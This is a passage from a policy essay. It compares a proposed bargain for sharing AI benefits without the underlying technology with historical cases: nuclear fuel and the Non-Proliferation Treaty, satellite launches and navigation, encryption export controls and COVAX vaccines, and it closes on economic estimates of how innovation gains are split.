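| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium |
| Small research reactors using denatured fuel | Enriching uranium |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel, with some supervision | Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it |
| | Research on atomic explosives |

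The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because only the authority could make the fuel for national power reactors. Making that fuel would also release a great deal of usable energy. The advisers estimated that each kilowatt generated in safe reactors would require about one kilowatt generated in dangerous reactors, so the authority would generate about half of all atomic power.

To denature uranium or plutonium, the authority would mix in another isotope of the same element that spoils the material for explosives but leaves it usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry can't remove the added isotope. The advisers thought that a state that seized the material from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

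Twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project were more cautious in a statement the State Department released that April. They agreed that a state would probably need one to three years to build a plant for removing the denaturant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But if such a plant might already exist, they thought it unwise to count on even one year. They wrote that denaturing could make controls more flexible, but that no system relying on it alone would be safe.

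The assumption has held up fairly well for uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel is denatured in the 1946 sense, because the uranium-238 in it prevents a nuclear explosion. But undoing this has become easier. In 1946, separating isotopes took some of the largest industrial buildings in the world, whereas a modern centrifuge hall is small enough to build inside a mountain.

The assumption was wrong for plutonium. The proposed denaturant, plutonium-240, gives off stray neutrons that can set off a bomb too early. Jones (2019), in *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, traces the idea to the war years, when these neutrons ruled out a simple gun-type plutonium bomb. The bomb project turned to implosion, which brings the material together much faster. The 1946 advisers knew about implosion but doubted that anyone would find a way to use denatured material effectively. In 1962 the United States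 exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* calls the test successful and puts the yield at less than 20 kilotons.

The government kept the test secret until 1977. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used* (Jones 2013) describes a long controversy over the details, including how much plutonium-240 the device contained. The amount matters because fuel left in a power reactor for years contains more plutonium-240 than fuel taken out early. Still, for fifteen years American officials had evidence against part of the technical case for sharing reactors, and most other governments did not.

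The advisers had warned that the line between safe and dangerous work would shift, and that any authority unable to keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence. The United States took a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and no such authority was created.

### Atoms for Peace, Article IV and India

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would allocate it for peaceful uses. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States and other suppliers shared fuel, but they also exported research reactors, trained foreign scientists and published work they had kept secret, including methods for extracting plutonium. The agency was founded in 1957 as the IAEA and has spent far more of its time on inspections and technical help than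 on storing uranium.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made help with peaceful nuclear energy part of a formal bargain. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep their promises about weapons. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The article doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran and many other states hold that the right covers both, while American governments have usually denied that there is any specific right to enrich.

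Article IV therefore makes the nuclear case weaker evidence that states will settle for benefits without the technology. If near-nuclear states used their bargaining power to obtain Article IV, as Stafford and Trager's account suggests, they asked for technology as well as electricity. The treaty mostly offered technology under inspection. Suppliers later began selling fuel while withholding the plants that make it, largely because of India's 1974 nuclear test.

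India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India could fuel it without relying on another country's enrichment plant, and Indian engineers had built a reprocessing plant on the same site. No international inspectors were monitoring the plutonium. By then Canada and the United States had little left to withhold that would have prevented the test.

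American companies built the first two reactors at India's Tarapur power station in the 1960s. The reactors needed enriched fuel, which the United States had agreed to supply for thirty years, and they operated under international inspection. India is not known to have made weapons from their plutonium. Foreign fuel and inspections seem to have kept Tarapur from contributing to India's weapons, while an Indian reactor with neither did contribute to them.

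But Tarapur also showed India that a supplier might not keep its promise. Congress tightened American export law in 1978, and the fuel shipments stopped a few years later, well before the thirty years were up. France took over the supply, followed later by Russia and China. India kept the plant running because it could find another supplier. Lusara might likewise keep its access to AI if a hosted service ended and a rival company was willing to sell.

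After the 1974 test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain their sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. This restored something like the 1946 division between safe and dangerous activities, except that the exporters themselves decided what counted as dangerous, and no international authority owned it.

### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to test whether states that received more civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes. They were, even after allowing for other influences such as military threats, and the effect was stronger for states in dangerous regions. About 80% of the states that began weapons programmes had already received civilian aid.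 The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such aid was available.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many states that never sought a bomb also received aid. The statistical comparison is better evidence, but it cannot fully control for leaders' private intentions, and a government already considering a weapon has a reason to sign civilian agreements. Counting agreements also gives training a few engineers the same weight as selling a large reactor.

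Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that, over roughly the second half of the twentieth century, states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than states without them to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a state more capable of building a bomb, but argues that two political effects offset this. Other governments watch a state with power reactors more closely, so they are more likely to catch a secret weapons project. Sanctions also hurt such a state more, because its reactors need foreign fuel and parts.

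Taiwan and South Korea fit this account. Both explored routes to plutonium in the 1970s while building power reactors with American help, and both backed down when the United States threatened to withdraw that help. Israel, Iraq and Libya, by contrast, pursued weapons without a commercial power reactor.

Energy programmes may still carry some risk despite Miller's result, because so few states have ever sought nuclear weapons that a statistical test could easily miss a real but moderate effect. The two studies also measure different things, because a state can sign a dozen cooperation agreements without building a power station. Both could be right, since aid can greatly increase the relative risk while the absolute risk stays low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state in a thousand starts a weapons programme in a typical year and that civilian aid makes this five times as likely.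 Even then, 995 of every 1,000 recipients would not start a programme that year.

Neither study isolates the effect of supplying fuel and reactors without enrichment or reprocessing, the arrangement that matters most here. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) comes closer by examining sensitive help, such as weapon designs, bomb material or the plants to make it. Kroenig found that states that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that didn't. There have been few such transfers, and suppliers presumably chose partners that were already interested in weapons. Still, his finding supports treating enrichment and reprocessing as more dangerous than other nuclear assistance.

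According to Miller's explanation, a supplier can enforce restraint because the customer depends on the supplier. Lusara's cabinet dislikes that same dependence in hosted AI, but any guarantee strong enough to remove it would also remove some of the supplier's means of enforcing the deal.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Fuel banks are meant to reassure buyers that they won't be cut off from fuel, without spreading enrichment to more countries. The idea for the largest international one dates from 2006, when the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, if governments added $100 million. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, puts the total at $150 million, enough to run the bank for twenty years. The United States gave nearly $50 million, and the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway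 and Kazakhstan also contributed.

The bank opened in October 2019 at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, which owns the stock, it holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound used to make reactor fuel. This could power a large city for three years. Vologodskaya (2026), in *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, describes the stock as one full load for a standard 1,000-megawatt reactor. The bank could therefore supply a country with one or two reactors temporarily, but would hardly help one with a fleet as large as South Korea's.

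A state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it can't get fuel elsewhere. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA in force, and the agency's board must not be considering any problem with how the state is carrying it out. The state does not have to renounce enrichment. These conditions make sense because the agency mustn't fuel a weapons programme, but they exclude states under suspicion, which are the most likely to lose their ordinary supply.

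No state seems to have used the bank so far. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports the plant's statement that no state had requested any of the uranium since the bank opened, and Vologodskaya's January 2026 article says all 60 containers were still in storage. This may simply mean that the commercial market works, but it also means nobody knows how well the bank would work in a crisis, when a government might want to stop the IAEA's board or the countries along the route from helping its opponent.

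Supplier states have made similar offers. Russia keeps a guaranteed reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, the United States also has a reserve, and Britain led a proposal under which governments would promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. These offers supplement a market with several sellers, which probably reassures buyers more than any of the guarantees.

Large states do not rely entirely on that market either. In 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers for a few years, and began paying to expand enrichment at home. Russia responded with its own restrictions. Even Kazakhstan, which hosts the fuel bank, wants a separate supply. In Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026), the head of its atomic energy agency describes a planned reserve for domestic use only, with spare fuel at each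 future power station and perhaps a stock of low-enriched uranium.

### States that gave up enrichment, and states that want it

The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a state that accepted nuclear fuel without the technology to make it. In 2009 it gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a nuclear agreement with the United States. It now runs four South Korean-built reactors at Barakah, which supply about a quarter of its electricity. American officials and legislators came to call these terms the "gold standard" and hoped other buyers would accept them.

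The agreement also guarantees the UAE terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, and lets the UAE ask to renegotiate if one of those states gets better terms.

Saudi Arabia's agreement may now bring this clause into use. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed it on 22 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, after years of argument in Washington over whether to insist on the gold standard. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the deal, writes in *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* that the reported terms open a possible route to enrichment on Saudi soil, at first below 5% and potentially up to 20% after further review.

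The administration classified the whole text of the agreement when it went to Congress in August. AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) calls this unusual, since earlier agreements of this type were public, apart from some annexes. Congress could still block the deal, but by early December this looked unlikely. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the Arab Gulf States Institute, a research centre in Washington, expected the deal to come into force later that month, although the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

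Saudi Arabia says its aims are civilian. But its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did, and an enrichment plant would bring it much closer to being able to do so. Washington also had commercial reasons to agree, because it wants American companies to win reactor contracts that might otherwise go to competitors. Competition among suppliers protects a customer from being cut off, but it also helps the customer bargain for things the suppliers had meant to withhold.

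South Korea has benefited greatly from nuclear power using uranium enriched abroad, and it even exports reactors, yet its governments have long wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to both, for peaceful uses. South Korea's practical reasons include crowded storage for spent fuel and worry about Russian supplies. Some South Korean politicians also want the option of building nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell from the outside how much each reason matters.

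Iran has refused to give up enrichment more openly than any other state. Its one large power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on fuel from Russia, and Russia takes back the spent fuel, so Iran's nuclear electricity doesn't depend on its centrifuges. In 2006 six major powers offered it assured fuel and modern reactors if it suspended enrichment, and it declined. Iranian officials say foreign suppliers can't be trusted, and they cite Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France in which the Shah's government bought a stake in the 1970s. After the 1979 revolution Iran never received any of the plant's uranium.

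That grievance explains why Iran might want to make its own reactor fuel, but not why it has enriched uranium far beyond the level Bushehr can use. Al Bayan reports an IAEA estimate of about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%. It also reports an argument from Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, that if a fuel bank lets such states buy fuel, they have to explain why they would pay so much for their own enrichment plants.

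War had not settled the dispute over Iran's uranium enrichment by late 2026. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June the two sides agreed on a memorandum requiring Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026), but it soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. In November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed an unconfirmed Saudi television report that Washington would now let Iran enrich to 3.67%. A few days later an Iranian spokesman denied any recent nuclear talks and said Iran would not suspend or reduce enrichment (Sputnik, *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately*, 2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the position is consistent with what Iran has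 said for years. On 1 December mediators were still trying to revive the negotiations (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

Iran's refusal is weak evidence that fuel without enrichment is a bad deal economically, since Iran may have had other reasons to refuse. But a non-proliferation regime has to deal with governments whatever their reasons, and assured fuel has not been enough to satisfy Iran.

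### How much of this applies to AI

Some scholars think the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every sector. It also argues that even an old nuclear weapon changes a state's position as soon as the state acquires it, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

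Bombs and reactors both need special materials that a few suppliers can withhold. The commentary's main argument is that AI has no equivalent input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse hardware. Once trained, a model is software that anyone can copy. The commentary favors building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, over creating an IAEA for AI.

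*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) bases its case for control on the fact that nobody could make bombs or power on a large scale without uranium. It concedes that control would be vastly harder if a common material such as clay or iron would do. The critics' objection is, in effect, that AI's inputs are more like clay than uranium.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, disputes this for the largest training runs. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Frontier training also needs huge, expensive and visible data centres. Belfield acknowledges that his argument depends on computing power continuing to drive progress and would weaken if developers found much better algorithms or could spread training across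 many sites.

Others use the nuclear comparison mainly for its politics. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that the physics differs. They describe nuclear weapons as profoundly changing warfare but little else, and expect AI's effects to be as deep and far broader. They are interested in the bargain behind NPT+ because the only multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent for a powerful military technology is non-proliferation combined with norms of use. This reasoning does not require chips to be like uranium.

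The critics' point about breadth matters even for the political comparison, because it affects how much a dependent state would suffer if it lost its supply. A state that loses its nuclear fuel can burn more gas or import electricity, and the UAE has plenty of gas. If Lusara's hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on AI, the country may have no such substitute. It would then want a much stronger guarantee than nuclear customers have accepted.

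A country that relies on a hosted AI model would also have less time to react to a cut-off than one that imports reactor fuel. A reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can keep spare fuel on site, so the government has months to negotiate or find another seller. A hosted model stops working for a customer as soon as the provider blocks the account. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. That uranium can fuel a reactor but can't be used in a bomb without an enrichment plant, whereas a reserve copy of a frontier model's weights is the restricted technology itself. A neutral body could perhaps keep the weights and run the model for stranded customers, but it would need its own data centres and would have to guard the weights as securely as the original developer does.

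The line between safe and dangerous equipment is also less clear for AI. Reactor fuel can't enrich more uranium, but chips that run a model can often help to train one. In this respect, selling a country a large stock of unrestricted chips is more like giving India the CIRUS reactor than like supplying Tarapur. Belfield proposes giving states access to advanced chips if they accept inspections. This follows the treaty's original bargain, in which states received technology under inspection, so it doesn't test whether they would accept AI's benefits without the inputs.

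An agreement that offered Lusara only hosted access would therefore promise less than Article IV does. Some states might still accept it, as the UAE accepted less than the treaty allowed in return for reactors and good relations with Washington. But the UAE insisted on a clause guaranteeing it terms as good as its neighbours', and Lusara's lawyers would probably ask for the same. If a supplier gave one ally the chips or weights that the agreement was meant to restrict, it could expect the other signatories to ask for them too.

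## Satellites, encryption and vaccines: products and services offered without the technology

American officials faced the same difficulty around 1970, when they were deciding whose satellites to launch. One of them warned in an internal memo, now in the US National Archives, that if the United States launched a Canadian satellite outside the international system, it would have no way to refuse the Europeans. A country could then buy a launch from the Americans without learning to build rockets. A few suppliers later provided satellite navigation, encryption software and Covid-19 vaccines to most of the world, also while keeping the technology.

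### Satellite launches

Governments founded the Intelsat consortium in 1964 to run one commercial satellite network for the whole world. An American company, Comsat, managed it and at first held 61% of the shares. By the early 1970s about half of Intelsat's capital came from the United States, but Intelsat spent 92% of its money there.

In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites of their own, called Symphonie. *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), a CIA report, concluded that a primary motive was to improve Europe's position in aerospace technology. The two governments also hoped for profit, prestige and a larger share of Intelsat's contracts. By 1970 the projected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million.

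The United States had long launched European scientific satellites free or cheaply. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee, provided both sides agreed the satellite was experimental. Symphonie's directors concluded that the Americans would not launch a commercial successor that competed with Intelsat.

The conditions then changed several times. In 1970 the United States offered to launch any European communications satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it, which the Europeans took to require a two-thirds majority. A few months later, the United States wanted two-thirds to vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members, so the change raised the number of supporting votes Europe needed from about 26 to about 52. NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971), a memo by its deputy administrator, records that two White House advisers thought a later version of the conditions was still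 a "blatant U.S. veto".

In a September 1971 letter, which NASA later published, the United States offered the Europeans more generous terms. It would launch satellites that Intelsat had approved or that the United States had supported within Intelsat, and would charge Europeans the same as American private customers. It would also sell them complete rockets to launch from their own sites. But if a communications satellite had neither Intelsat's approval nor American support, Washington would decide for itself whether to launch it. In 1972 it refused to support a European network that would also serve North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

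Europe's own rocket, Europa II, had failed in November 1971. According to the European Space Agency's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* (2014), France proposed a replacement a year later, offering to bear the development risks and most of the cost if its partners paid 40%. Ministers approved the new rocket, Ariane, on 1 August 1973. It first flew in December 1979, eleven years after NASA's reply about Symphonie.

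Symphonie flew on American rockets in 1974 and 1975 because Ariane was not ready. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes a contract that limited the satellites to experimental and humanitarian uses. The agreement may have been slightly looser than this, since France and West Germany also promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if the satellites went into regular operation.

They signed that agreement in June 1974, ten months after the vote for Ariane, so it can't have caused the decision. The earlier conditions probably contributed to it. Hubert Curien, who headed both the French space agency and ESA, said that Symphonie had helped lead to Ariane, in remarks that appear in Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. André Lebeau, another former head of the French agency, thought that Ariane's supporters would never have won if the Americans had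 sold the two launches without special conditions.

Both men belonged to the institutions that built Ariane. Other governments also had other reasons to agree. West Germany and Britain signed a package that included their favourite projects as well, a laboratory for the American space shuttle and a maritime communications satellite. Only France and Belgium supported a European rocket throughout. American policy seems to have strengthened the French case but not to have been enough to persuade everyone else.

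Ariane later won customers from the American launchers, including Intelsat, which booked it for three satellites because commercial flights on the space shuttle were in doubt (Los Angeles Times, 1986). But Europe has not remained independent throughout. In 2023, when one Ariane model had stopped flying and the next had not yet started, the European Commission signed a €180 million deal for the American company SpaceX to launch European navigation satellites (The Parliament Magazine, *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*).

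### Satellite navigation

The United States gives the Global Positioning System (GPS) signal to anyone with a receiver. During the 1990s the American military kept a more precise signal for itself and added errors to the public one, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Users didn't have to pay or sign an agreement, but they had no guarantee of service.

The European Union asked for a share of control over GPS. In talks in 1998 the United States refused, mainly for military reasons. If Europe accepted GPS as the global standard, the United States would consider a statement of intent to keep the signal free, stop degrading it and give notice before any planned withdrawal. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) rejected this "zero option" and proposed a separate European system.

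The Commission objected to relying on a foreign system for safety, and it feared that a monopolist might start charging. It also wanted European firms to compete in a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. GPS also had technical faults, such as poor coverage in cities and the far north. The Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2–2.9 billion, plus €140–205 million a year to run.

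In May 2000 President Clinton announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that the deliberate errors in GPS signals would end that night, making civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate. The signal would stay free, but the White House (2000) said in a briefing that the United States could still block GPS over a particular region.

Europe continued with Galileo, slowly and at much greater expense than planned. Private investors were supposed to share the cost, but negotiations with them had stalled by 2007, when the European Commission published *Galileo at a Cross-Road*, and taxpayers paid instead. Galileo's first services began in 2016. For 2014–2020 alone, the EU budgeted about €7 billion for Galileo and a smaller system that improves GPS signals over Europe.

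The Commission had also specified in 1999 that Europe must be able to deny Galileo to an enemy in wartime. A country that relies on Galileo to escape American control could therefore still have its access cut off by Europe.

China began its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. It offered regional service by 2012 and completed its global network in 2020. The government says it built the system for national security and economic and social development. Press reports commonly put the cost at about $10 billion, but outsiders can't easily check this figure. A retired Chinese colonel later said that the army had lost track of two missiles near Taiwan in 1996 after a disruption to GPS. Even if he was right, the incident could not have prompted the project, which had begun two years earlier.

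China also joined Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2003 and pledged €200 million, but Europe kept it out of the encrypted service for governments. This probably gave China another reason to expand its own system, BeiDou.

### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Longer keys are safer because an eavesdropper trying every possible key has more to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. A 128-bit key therefore has about 300 trillion trillion (2⁸⁸) times as many.

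In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. American companies could sell web browsers with 128-bit encryption keys at home but generally had to limit the versions they sold abroad to 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of these 40-bit keys in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

Lotus, an American software company, found a compromise for its office program Notes. The export edition had 64-bit keys, but it gave the US National Security Agency 24 of the bits in a form only the agency could read, so the agency had to search for only 40 bits while anyone else had to search for all 64. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but it still caused a scandal in Sweden in 1997, when a newspaper reported that members of parliament and tax officials were using the program.

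Foreign customers had alternatives. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The German company Brokat sold banks software that added 128-bit protection to weakened American browsers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

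The US government relaxed its encryption export rules in stages from 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a technical review, so the strictest controls on mass-market software had lasted about a decade.

Two accounts of why the controls failed appeared in 2026, when analysts were comparing encryption with AI models. The Solicitors Journal (2026) emphasises that strong encryption was freely available worldwide, so the limits hurt American companies without improving security much. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also credits commercial demand and collective pressure from Europe. She says the EU secured better terms for its members first, while African states benefited only later and had no part in the negotiations. She may stress Europe's role because she wants African governments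 to bargain together over AI. Given the 800 foreign products, the controls would probably have struggled even without European pressure.

The weakened encryption products failed commercially because weakening them removed the security that buyers wanted. Encryption strong enough to protect a bank's messages from thieves also stopped the police from reading a criminal's messages. The United States could sell strong encryption and still let the police read those messages only by keeping a spare key, which foreign buyers did not want it to have.

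The weak versions also remained available after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites, including some belonging to the American government, still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could force modern browsers to use them.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The World Health Organization, the vaccine alliance Gavi and other bodies launched COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them among countries. Donors paid for the doses sent to 92 poorer economies. Recipients had to prepare a plan for using the vaccines and agree to protect manufacturers from the cost of injury claims.

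COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. India then restricted exports in March 2021 during a severe wave of infections, and the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's main early supplier, didn't resume deliveries to the scheme until November. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten Africans had completed a first course of vaccination.

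Deliveries later improved, and by the time COVAX closed in December 2023, it had shipped nearly two billion doses to 146 economies. In the poorer economies it served, 57% of people had completed a first course, compared with 67% worldwide. The scheme eventually supplied most of the promised benefit, but many recipients waited for it through the most dangerous months of the pandemic.

Manufacturers shared production know-how much less widely. AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute, but Moderna and Pfizer declined to teach a WHO-backed programme in South Africa their newer mRNA method, which delivers genetic instructions to the body's cells. Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but a patent rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know.

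The programme began in June 2021 at Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town. Its scientists used public information about Moderna's vaccine to make a first laboratory batch in about eight months. They planned to teach the process to 15 manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries. But the vaccine still had to be tested and produced at factory scale, and it did not reach the public during the pandemic. As demand for Covid-19 vaccines fell, the programme turned to other diseases.

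Even a company that had the know-how could struggle to find buyers. Aspen, a large South African manufacturer, obtained a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine under its own brand. By mid-2022 it had received no orders, because the shortage was over and buyers could get doses elsewhere. African governments still want local production. In 2021 the African Union set a target for the continent to make 60% of the vaccines it uses by 2040, up from about 1%.

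### Why some recipients built their own

Most recipients that wanted an alternative had to depend on the supplier for years while they built it:

| | What the supplier could stop | How long an alternative took |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite launches | Any future launch | 11 years from NASA's reply about Symphonie to Ariane's first flight |
| Satellite navigation | The signal over a chosen region | Galileo: 17 years from proposal to first services. BeiDou: 26 years from the start of the project to global coverage |
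| Encryption | Sales of strong products, but not the use of copies already abroad | Almost none, since strong software was already circulating |
| mRNA vaccines | The next shipment | Eight months to a laboratory batch, but no product during the pandemic |

The weakness of the products on offer best explains how foreign customers responded to the encryption controls. They wanted strong encryption, and after 2000 most had little reason to avoid American products. Better products did not satisfy everyone, as China and Russia continued to develop national ciphers.

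Galileo helps show whether Europe was more concerned about the accuracy of GPS or about depending on the United States for it. The United States fixed one of the biggest faults in GPS when it stopped deliberately degrading the signal, before Europe had spent much on an alternative. That should have weakened support for Galileo if accuracy had been the main concern. But a Commission statement in Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002) warned against continued dependence on an American monopoly. The Commission also called GPS less advanced and less reliable, though it was trying to persuade reluctant governments and had every reason to use all its arguments.

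Fear of a cut-off is harder to separate from industrial ambition. A government that wants to subsidise its aerospace companies can cite security to justify the expense, and one that does fear a cut-off will probably give the contracts to its own companies anyway. The CIA memo on Symphonie is useful evidence because its analysts were not campaigning for the project. They put technology first among the motives, although American officials may have found it easier to blame European ambition than their own launch conditions.

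Building an alternative could also improve the supplier's offer. According to the CIA, non-American firms received none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3% on the second, 6% on the third and at least 28% on the fourth. Its analysts thought Symphonie's sponsors had achieved some of what they wanted before either of its satellites flew. This fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which a laggard gets a share because it could otherwise compete.

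The vaccine shortage gave governments a practical reason to distrust foreign supply. India's own people needed doses, so it had reason to restrict exports even without hostility toward the countries waiting for them. GPS avoids this problem because another user in Lusara doesn't reduce the service available to one in Ohio. Hosted AI falls somewhere in between because every answer uses some computing time. If chips ran short, a supplier might serve domestic hospitals and companies first, even if it had no quarrel with Lusara.

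### The states that built nothing

The United States, Russia, China and the EU have global satellite navigation systems, while India and Japan have regional ones. Even if every EU member counts as a builder, about 160 of the United Nations' 193 members rely entirely on foreign satellites. This suggests that states usually tolerate dependence, but many could never have afforded an alternative. Even the original cost estimate for Galileo, the EU's system, would have been a huge expense for a country like Lusara.

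Wealthier states that chose to do without their own rockets or navigation systems provide better evidence. Canada has built many satellites and pays others to launch them. Britain cancelled its Black Arrow rocket in 1971 because American launches were cheaper, although the last rocket put a satellite in orbit later that year. When it left the EU, Britain lost access to the secure government service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. It considered building its own system, at an estimated £3–5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020. Britain and Canada are close American allies, so states with worse relations with the United States may be less willing to depend on it.

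Competition among suppliers makes dependence easier to accept, as it does with nuclear fuel. An ordinary phone in Lusara can now receive American, European, Russian and Chinese navigation signals, so losing one would often make little difference. Lusara has this protection partly because other states refused to depend on GPS.

These four cases can't establish how often recipients build their own version instead of relying on the supplier. Historians and journalists remember projects like Ariane, whose anniversaries ESA celebrates, more than decisions not to build. A fair estimate would require a list of technologies that countries could obtain as products or services, including ordinary ones such as jet engines and office software, and a count of how many capable recipients built their own. That list would probably contain far more examples of continued dependence than the cases here.

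But it would also include states that had not yet started building their own systems. The European Commission noted in 1999 that Japan had issued a joint statement with the United States recognising GPS as a global standard. In 2010, Japan launched the first satellite of a regional system that supplements GPS. South Korea has used GPS for decades and plans to complete its own regional system by 2035.

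## Economic measurement: how much of the gain comes from using AI and how much from producing it

Countries that rely on foreign navigation satellites still benefit, because their drivers, farmers and phone makers can use the signal. Whether a country can benefit as much from foreign AI depends on how the gains are split among the people and firms that use a model, the company that provides it, and the owners of inputs such as chips. Hosted access would make Lusara only a user, so what it gives up by accepting depends on how much the providers and input owners keep.

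### What innovators keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates how much of the gain from innovation in general goes to innovators. Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a firm earns by introducing something new, above the normal return on its capital. Using data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to customers, mostly through lower prices.

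He estimated that innovators at first captured only about 7% of the value, and judged that this profit then shrank by about a fifth each year as rivals caught up. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year to society forever. The inventor would earn $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second, and so on. The total would be $35 million, about what society gains from the invention every four months.

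This is encouraging for Lusara, but it depends partly on competitors copying the innovation, which shrinks the innovator's profits. An NPT+ regime would limit who may copy it. If the profits never shrank, the innovator in Nordhaus's calculation would keep the full 7%, and probably more, since a developer with few rivals can charge more from the start. A regime that restricts AI development could therefore raise the price of the benefits it is supposed to share, unless it also took steps to limit prices.

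Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson have tried to measure how the gains from generative AI are divided between users and producers. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, they reported asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average answer was $98. For 82 million users, this came to about $97 billion over 2024, while four leading providers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States. People are not very good at pricing things they get free, so the total is rough. The ratio may also have been unusually favourable to users, because investors were paying for much of the service.

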